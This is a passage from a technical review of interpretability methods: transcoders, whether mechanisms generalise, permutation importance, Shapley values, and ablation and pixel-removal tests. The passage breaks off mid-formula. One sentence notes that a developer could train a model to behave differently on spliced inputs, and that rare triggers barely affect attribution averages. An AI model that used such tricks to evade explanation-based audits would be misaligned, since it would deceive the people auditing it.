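A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, features at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers replace the network's multilayer perceptrons with transcoders to get a replacement model, then draw an attribution graph of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

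The replacement model behind such a graph matches the original exactly on that prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, researchers keep the attention patterns from the original run and add error terms for whatever the transcoders missed. The match is guaranteed by construction, like the match between SHAP's scores and the model's output. It therefore provides no evidence about another prompt, which would need its own error terms.

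Without these corrections, results from transcoders vary widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about half the prompts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using its own prompts about how AI agents store and retrieve information. The two tests also used different models and transcoders, so the difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone, but it shows that a figure from one narrow set of prompts may not apply elsewhere.

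The choice of measure also matters. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports that they typically explain 70–80% of the variance in the layers' outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes this kind of score from how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original model's predictions. On ordinary web text, transcoders had a reconstruction error between those of two simplifications that kept the network's own neurons, but their final predictions diverged substantially more from the original's. Small errors in many layers can evidently add up. All these figures measure what transcoders miss before any shift in the input, so they don't show how much more transcoders miss on unfamiliar text.

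### Whether a mechanism carries over

Simplified heads and lists of features are approximations, so it is unsurprising that they fail outside the data used to make them. According to a common argument, a correctly identified mechanism should also hold on new inputs. If a network really adds two numbers by a certain procedure, that procedure should also work for numbers nobody has tested. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the careful claim that an account of a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the mechanism and break competing shortcuts.

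The condition that the shift preserves the mechanism needs an independent check. Otherwise, someone defending the explanation could excuse any failed prediction by saying that the mechanism had stopped operating.

The best support comes from an experiment that includes such a check. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their five tasks, the model says whether the price of an item lies between two limits, and the shift replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. In another, indirect object identification, the names come from a different language. Their strongest method works as follows:

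1. On familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activity that holds a key intermediate result.
2. Run the model on the new input and record both its answer and that part of its activity.
3. Patch the recorded activity into runs on several of the familiar inputs.
4. Measure how much probability these runs give to the model's answer on the new input. If it is high on average, predict that the answer is correct.

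The researchers reasoned that if the model is using the mechanism that works on familiar inputs, the intermediate result should lead to the same answer whatever the surrounding text. They scored predictions by AUC-ROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher rating than an incorrect one. On average, the method improved this score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or probes that did not account for what the activity does.

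So knowing the mechanism a model uses on familiar data helps to predict its behaviour on new data. But the method works by detecting inputs on which the mechanism breaks down, so it is useful only because the mechanism does not carry over to every input. It also predicts only whether an answer is right, and it requires a task whose mechanism researchers have at least partly worked out.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence against a simple version of the claim in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to come after its partner. The string ")(" satisfies the counting rule but not the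 nesting rule. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on strings like ")(", different groups of networks followed different rules.

Some networks had heads whose attention on familiar strings tracked where the nesting rule was broken. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so looking inside a network helped predict its behaviour. The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of tracking head got worse at applying the nesting rule, but those with the other, more common type got better. The more common type therefore worked against the rule, even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it. A quarter of these heads also changed which positions they favoured on new strings.

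Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, a circuit can pass an ablation test on familiar data even though it omits components the model needs on other inputs.

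A few networks instead judged new strings solely by whether the first symbol was an opening bracket. These networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks unneeded weights. They couldn't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers think the shortcut is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Even a perfectly accurate account of how such a network handles familiar strings would miss this shortcut.

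These were tiny networks trained on an artificial task, and Li and colleagues could relate attention patterns to rules only because they had trained hundreds of networks to compare. They found a similar predictive pattern in 79 models that turn English statements into questions, but ablation left those models' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged. An earlier paper on brackets, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), found that many different attention patterns solve the task almost optimally, so good performance can't be used to identify the mechanism, as with the two sorting programs.

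Nainani and colleagues' results partly support the claim, because the heads kept their roles on the new prompts, and partly count against it, because connections that had seemed irrelevant became important. Friedman and colleagues' results count against the claim less directly. The networks still found matching brackets in new structures, but the simplified description of how they did it failed.

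A mechanism may therefore carry over to new inputs, but an explanation of it can still be wrong on them if it is too coarse or if a component it leaves out becomes active. Huang and colleagues' check could catch the second kind of failure. Suppose an analyst of the 21-bit model knows only that it returns the first bit. She takes an input with the pattern and patches the activity that represents its first bit into runs on ordinary inputs. Those runs return that bit, but the model returned the opposite bit on the original input, which shows that something else also affects the output. But she can run the check only if she already has an input with the pattern.

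## Shapley values and permutation importance on impossible inputs

Some explanation methods measure how much a model relies on a feature by changing that feature and keeping the rest of the record, which can produce a combination of values that no real record has. The model's output for that combination still goes into the explanation. Even if an analyst supplies only ordinary data, the scores can therefore depend on how the model behaves far from that data.

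Two popular methods do this. Permutation importance scores each feature over a whole dataset, and Shapley values score the features of a single input.

### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman devised permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works with any model. A tester shuffles one column in a table of records, runs the model on the altered table and sees how much worse the predictions get. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the score as

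importance of feature j = Σ [ L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − L(y, f(x)) ]

where the sum runs over the records, y is the correct answer for record x, and L is the loss.

The shuffle ignores the other columns. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a table with columns for sex and pregnancy, it produces rows for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Some features are exact functions of others. In gamma-ray astronomy, for example, analysts calculate a density from the size, width and length of a telescope image. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns that shuffling such a feature creates events that never appear in nature, and that the effect on the scores is not negligible.

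For example, suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, and the correct answer is x1. The model returns x1, but adds 4 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

| x1 | x2 | Share of real records | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Half | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | Half | 1 |

The model makes no errors on real records. Shuffling x2 turns a quarter of them into the third row, where the model returns 5 instead of 1, so the mean absolute error rises from 0 to 1. The error would stay at 0 without the added term, so the importance of x2 comes entirely from an input that never occurs.

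### Why correlated features look important

Training can produce something like this term by accident, because the data contain no information about the third row. Hooker and Mentch studied this in simulations where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. Two of the five, x1 and x2, had a correlation of 0.9, and the other eight features were independent. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 records.

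A correct ranking would put x1 and x2 tied with the other three features of weight 1. The linear models gave that ranking, but the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above the other three, and often above a feature of weight 1.2. When all ten features were independent, all three kinds of model gave the correct ranking.

To explain the error, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler simulation in which only x1 affects the outcome and x2 is correlated with x1. Plotted on a square, the real records lie near the diagonal, while the shuffled ones fill the whole square. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each. Few or no training records lie in the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, so a rectangle that covers the corner must also include records from outside it. In some trees, those are records where both features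 are high, which gives roughly the right prediction. In others, they are records where both are low. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its output in that part of the square changes with x2 even though the outcome does not.

Neural networks go wrong in another way, because their outputs away from the diagonal depend largely on chance during training. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that predictions varied much more from one network to the next away from the diagonal than near it.

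The forest responds to x2 in the empty corners, so a high score for x2 is correct about the forest as a mathematical function. But it is misleading about how the forest treats real records and about what drives the outcome in the world. Hooker and Mentch judged the scores by what drives the outcome, using the weights in the simulation as their standard of correctness.

### Conditional permutation and refitting

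Hooker and Mentch compare several alternatives that avoid impossible records:

- Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value with one drawn from its distribution given the record's other features, so that no man becomes pregnant.
- Dropping and refitting means training a new model without the feature and measuring the loss of accuracy.
- Permuting and refitting means training a new model on the table with the shuffled column, which keeps the number of features the same.

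In the simulation with ten features, these methods all produced about the same ranking. They also gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated, because each can partly stand in for the other. For a linear model in which the feature has weight β, the expected scores per record are

ordinary permutation: 2β² × variance of the feature

conditional permutation: 2β² × variance of the feature given the others

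If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of one given the other is only 19% of its overall variance. In the two-feature example, this conditional variance is zero, so conditional permutation gives both features a score of 0, although the model's output depends only on x1.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. One way to permute conditionally is to sort records into bins by their other features and shuffle within each bin. The paper points out that with many features, the bins have to be large to contain enough records, so shuffling within them again produces impossible combinations.

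Refitting has a different drawback, which is that the score measures how well a new model performs without the feature. An applicant who wants to know why a lender's model rejected her application learns little from a new model that played no part in the decision.

The choice of method matters on real data too. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they permuted it and refitted the model, probably because other features, such as the month, carry much of the same information.

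Researchers have recently looked for ways to detect or avoid the exaggeration. *TRIP* (2025) gives a statistical test for it. In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher under ordinary permutation than under conditional permutation, while independent features scored similarly under both. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* proposes adding up the changes in a model's output as a feature moves through short intervals, which keeps each change close to real records. But Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, claim that extrapolation errors occur in all non-trivial measures of importance. One of their three proposals is a restricted version of accumulated local effects.

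### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Suppose the participants join one at a time. The amount each one adds to the proceeds depends on who joined earlier, so a participant's Shapley value is the average amount she adds over every possible order.

To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input's features as the participants. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

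φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this becomes

φ_1 = ½ [ v(1) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(1 and 2) − v(2) ]

and likewise for φ_2. The values add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output. The number of sets doubles with every additional feature, so software such as SHAP usually relies on a sample of them.

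A model can't run without some of its features, so calculating v(S) requires filling in the missing values. There are two main ways to do this. Let x be the input to be explained.

- Marginal (or interventional) filling takes the missing features from records drawn at random, whatever values the known features have.
- Conditional (or observational) filling takes them only from records that agree with x on the features in S.

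In both cases, v(S) is the average output over the completed inputs. The two methods give the same result if the features are independent. Otherwise, marginal filling can combine one person's sex with another person's pregnancy status. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls this splicing and illustrates it with a handwritten digit in which some of the original pixels are replaced with pixels from elsewhere.

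Here is v(S) for the two-feature model when both features are 1:

| Known features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The 3 arises because marginal filling sets x2 to 0 half the time, which gives an output of 5, and to 1 the other half, which gives 1. Under conditional filling, x2 must be 1 because every real record with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1. The Shapley values are therefore

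marginal: φ_1 = ½(3 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and φ_2 = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 3) = −1

conditional: φ_1 = φ_2 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Each pair adds up to 0.5, the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.5. The marginal value of x2 is −1 because setting x2 to 1 prevents the model from adding 4, although the model never adds 4 on real data.

Without the added term, the model returns x1, and the marginal values become 0.5 and 0. The conditional values are still 0.25 and 0.25, although the model now ignores x2. A model that returned x2 and ignored x1 would also have these conditional values. Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for records that occur, so models that agree on all such records have the same conditional values.

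### The case for marginal filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the version of the example without the added term to argue that conditional filling is a mistake, because a feature that the model ignores should score zero.

Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Anyone who observes that x1 is 1 can infer that x2 is also 1, but setting the program's first input to 1 does not change the second. To measure the effect of setting x1, one should therefore let the other inputs vary as they normally do, which is marginal filling. This holds however the features affect one another in the world, because the numbers entered into the program are separate from the things they describe. SHAP's original theory called for conditional filling, which its software approximated with marginal filling.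 Janzing and colleagues think the theory should have called for marginal filling.

They also tested both methods on linear models and found smaller errors with marginal filling. However, they defined the correct score as the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the software calculates marginal values well, but not that marginal values are the right ones to calculate.

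Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem with conditional values in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero scores. In a fairness audit, such a score could convince people that a model uses a feature it ignores.

Conditional values can also be fragile, because they require records that match the input. If every value in the input is unique in the data, the only matching record is the input itself, and all the features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data causes this. Averaging over similar records instead of exact matches helps, but it is unclear how similar they should be.

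They propose filling in every missing feature from one chosen baseline input. For a refused loan, for instance, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that the scores cover only things she can change. They acknowledge that this method can also construct unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out.

### The case for conditional filling

Supporters of conditional filling object to the use of impossible inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues that splicing is justified only if all the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management and thought marginal filling gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. The scores of 1.5 and −1 in the example fit this description, since the model's output on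 real data is always 0 or 1.

A nonzero score for an unused feature can also be informative. A lender may leave race out of a model that still uses features closely correlated with race, and a conditional Shapley value for race would reveal this indirect influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers see crediting indirect influence as an advantage, while others find it paradoxical.

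The same paper objects to both methods. Conditional filling requires an additional model of how the features are related, and errors in that model can make a conditional score wrong even if the analyst can query the model being explained perfectly. Marginal filling depends on the explained model's outputs for inputs outside the data distribution.

### Truth to the model and truth to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal and conditional Shapley values suit different purposes. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they reflect what the model does with its inputs, while conditional values also reflect how the features vary together, which makes them "true to the data".

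One of their examples is a linear model that predicts whether people in a US health survey will die within five years. The model uses four features, and body mass index is not one of them. Body mass index still had a nonzero conditional Shapley value, and including it in the explanation made the other features' scores smaller. The scores therefore depend partly on which features an analyst includes, even if the model does not use them.

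To test truth to the model, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average. The test confirms that marginal values measure how the function responds to such changes, but it doesn't show that an applicant could change one feature without changing others.

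One experiment tested truth to the data using gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values gave some credit to genes that the model had left out.

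That helps a biologist, but it isn't evidence that conditional values accurately describe the Lasso model. The researchers also found that marginal values worked about as well with an Elastic Net model, which spreads its weights across correlated features. This approach was simpler, and training the model took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

Marginal values are better than conditional values for learning how a model might behave on unusual inputs. The −1 in the two-feature example is a sign that the model behaves oddly outside the data, and the conditional values contain no such sign. But the −1 doesn't show where the odd behaviour occurs, and a rare trigger would barely change an average over many spliced inputs. A dishonest developer could also exploit the method by training a model to behave differently on spliced inputs.

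### Attempts at a compromise

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes ManifoldShap, which uses marginal filling but discards any completed input outside a chosen region Z around the data:

v(S) = average of f over marginally completed inputs that lie in Z

The model's behaviour outside Z then has no effect on the scores. The paper proves that, among value functions of a certain form with this kind of robustness, ManifoldShap is the closest to ordinary marginal filling. But if Z contains only the two real records in the two-feature example, ManifoldShap gives 0.25 and 0.25, the same as conditional filling, so a feature that the model ignores can still get credit. If Z contains all four inputs, the scores are 1.5 and −1 again. The scores therefore depend on the choice of Z, much as the worst case depends on the choice of the set C.

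*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how features affect one another to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. This suits questions about what would happen if a person changed something about her life, but analysts may not have the causal knowledge it requires. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the marginal and conditional approaches by presenting the model's behaviour and the dependencies between features as separate parts of one explanation.

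Work on conditional values has continued despite the criticism. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard and estimates them with large pretrained models for tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from the distribution of each one. Better estimators reduce errors from misjudging how features are related, but they can't remove the credit given to features the model ignores. In the two-feature example, x2 still gets 0.25 even though the relationship between the features is known exactly.

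*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit on ranking correlated features. A model that returns x1 and one that returns x2 fit the two-feature data equally well, and retraining could produce either. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must therefore be wrong about one of the models, unless it ties the two features. This problem comes from the choice between equally good models, so it would remain even if no method queried impossible inputs.

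### What a score implies about nearby inputs

People often use attribution scores to predict the effect of a small change, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

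- A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal filling have both properties. Conditional values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated. For example, a model that returns x1 has no x2 term, so linearity requires x2 to score 0, but the conditional value of x2 is 0.25. When the features are independent, conditional values equal marginal values, so the theorem still applies to them.

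For example, if a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score as f(x) minus the average output. Suppose two such models both return 0.5 for an applicant's income, but if her income rose slightly, one model's output would rise and the other's would fall. Both models could still have an average output of 0.4, because each can behave in any way at distant incomes. Income would then have a score of 0.1 under both models, so you can't tell from the score which way the output would move.

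Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible in a sufficiently rich class of models. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A user who wants to distinguish between two behaviours from the score alone must therefore accept

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with one behaviour, that the user identifies it correctly, and specificity is the same for the other. Tossing a coin achieves equality. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the models can take any two-piece linear form outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

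Shapley values fail in a similar way on the 21-bit model, although its features are bits and the theorem concerns continuous features. Suppose the first bit of the input is 1 and the input contains the pattern, so the model returns 0. The Shapley value of the first bit is about +0.40, and those of the other 20 bits sum to about −0.90. The positive score suggests that changing the first bit to 0 would lower the output, but that change would raise the output from 0 to 1. The score is positive because most of the sets in the calculation leave part of the pattern unknown, and the model then nearly always returns the first bit. Every input in this calculation is possible, so impossible inputs do not cause the misleading score.

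The theorem is about the worst case over models, so scores may still be informative about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages. In a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, a complete and linear score gets the sign of the local slope wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained neural networks on five tables and three sets of images, and checked the scores against the effects of changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing.

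*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it only shows that linear explanations can't capture highly complex models. But the models in the proof need only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood, and the family of curves is simpler still. *Sum-of-Parts* also claims that attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

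Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries give her a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features she varies together.

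She still has to decide which changes to try. In the two-feature data, changing x2 alone always creates a record that never occurs. That record may not matter if the model only receives genuine measurements, but it matters if an attacker can type any values into the form.

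## Removing parts of an input or a network

To find out whether part of an input or a network matters, researchers often remove it and measure how much worse the model does. But a photograph with holes in it, or a network with some of its internal activity missing, may be unlike anything that occurred in training. Performance can then drop because the part was important, or only because the model wasn't trained to handle the damage. Researchers have proposed several fixes, and each one changes what the test measures.

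### Retraining after removal

A deletion test checks an attribution method on images by covering the highest-scoring pixels with a uniform colour. If accuracy falls steeply, the method supposedly found the pixels that the model relies on. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall comes from the damage itself. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. But a new network of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

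Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore includes the retraining:

1. Use the original network to compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method. The table gives the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

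| Source of the ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that three popular methods ranked highest did less harm than removing random pixels. Two other methods did far better. Both compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squared gradients and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

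Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. They ranked the 12 uninformative features as the most important. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they reached the informative features.

As the researchers acknowledge, ROAR has the same drawback as dropping a feature and refitting, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. If two features are always equal and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can use the other instead, so an attribution method that correctly credits the feature the original model used would appear to have failed. Accuracy drops only when both are removed, which shows that they are redundant but not which one the original model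 used.

### Holes that give away the answer

ROAR has another flaw, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good attribution method marks the object's pixels. Removing those pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can answer from the hole's position. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

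The shapes of the holes alone can reveal a lot about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only these shapes reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. This may partly explain why popular methods did worse than random removal under ROAR, since random holes contain no information about the class.

Rong and colleagues fill in removed pixels so that the gaps are harder to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each neighbour that shares a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels from their regularity.

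One study ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When removed pixels were replaced with a uniform colour and the model was retrained, the two rankings were unrelated (rank correlation −0.01). The study's new way of filling in removed pixels raised the correlation to 0.61. One variant of integrated gradients moved from last of four to first when the most important pixels were removed first.

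Retraining also stopped making much difference. The rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. The researchers therefore dropped retraining, so their test, called Remove and Debias (ROAD), examines the original model rather than a retrained one. It takes less than 1% of the time needed with retraining.

Agreement between rankings is only indirect evidence that they are right, because two tests can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry attributions. It describes ROAR as widely adopted and cites work as recent as 2025 that uses it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels depends on the properties of images, so it can't be used for other data.

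### Training on incomplete text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) dispute the usual reason for avoiding damaged inputs. They argue that if a given trained model's confidence drops when a tester replaces some words, the replacement clearly caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar to the model means asking about a different model.

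They object to damaged inputs because people expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents of training, such as its random initial weights. Their extreme example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a marker for missing text leaves only the marker, so every score depends on the model's response to a symbol it never saw in training.

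Their remedy is to include damaged inputs in training. They pair each text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points.

It also made the method of removing words matter much less. For ordinary models, hiding words from the attention mechanism or replacing them with the marker worked best. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model often did more than 10 points worse. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, but a plausible replacement can also lower accuracy by changing what the sentence means, so this comparison may be unfair.

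The explanations' scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing those words lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models but only 32 in the specially trained ones. A larger drop would normally indicate a better explanation, but the researchers attribute the difference to how easily unfamiliar inputs push a model's confidence to an extreme.

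Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single explanation of the model that people will use. But it requires training that model in the special way first, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model. There is also no guarantee that the training removes all influence of chance.

### Four ways to replace a component's activity

A tester who ablates part of a network has to put something in its place. Suppose a component passes on a number a, which is 7, 9, 11 or 13 equally often, and the network outputs the distance between a and 10. Its output is therefore 3, 1, 1 or 3. There are four common replacements:

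- Zero ablation sets a to 0.
- Mean ablation sets a to its average over a dataset, here 10.
- Resample ablation takes a from another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation sets a to whichever constant does the least damage on average.

| Ablation | Value of a | Output | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 65 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Resample | 7, 9, 11 or 13 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
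| Optimal | 8 or 12 | 2 | 1 |

When the replacement is a constant, the last column follows from

mean squared change = variance of the normal output + (new output − average normal output)²

The normal output has a variance of 1 and an average of 2. The variance is the error from losing the value of a, and the squared term is the extra error from an unusual replacement, which is 64 for zero ablation, 4 for mean ablation and 0 for optimal ablation. Resample ablation uses only ordinary values, but they carry information from the wrong input, which doubles the variance.

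Averaging ordinary values can produce an abnormal one. Here, mean ablation makes the network output 0, which it never does otherwise. The optimal values of 8 and 12 never occur normally either, so even the least disruptive replacement puts the network in an artificial state.

### How the method changes a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the method for the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%:

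- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score. With ablation confined to the positions that the circuit's description calls for, the median was well over 100%, although this version represents the original hypothesis best.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at every word position lowered the score.
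- Using more sentences to calculate the mean raised it.

The result also depended on whether the scores were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from prompts on which the full model gives the two names almost the same probability, so they are a poor measure of the size of the circuit's error. The spread in the middle half is more worrying, because high and low scores offset each other in the average. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating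 both the average and the worst case.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of the characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, which makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, and three automatic methods based on resampling had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues counted only the connections needed under resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

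They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the explanation should cover how GPT-2 knows to produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only how GPT-2 chooses between the names. A claim that a circuit is 87% faithful is therefore incomplete unless the ablation method is given.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers often think that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activity, involving many neurons at once. To test a direction v, they patch only the part of the activity that lies along it. If p_A and p_B measure how far the activity on inputs A and B extends along v, then patching from A into B gives

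patched activity = activity on B + (p_A − p_B) v

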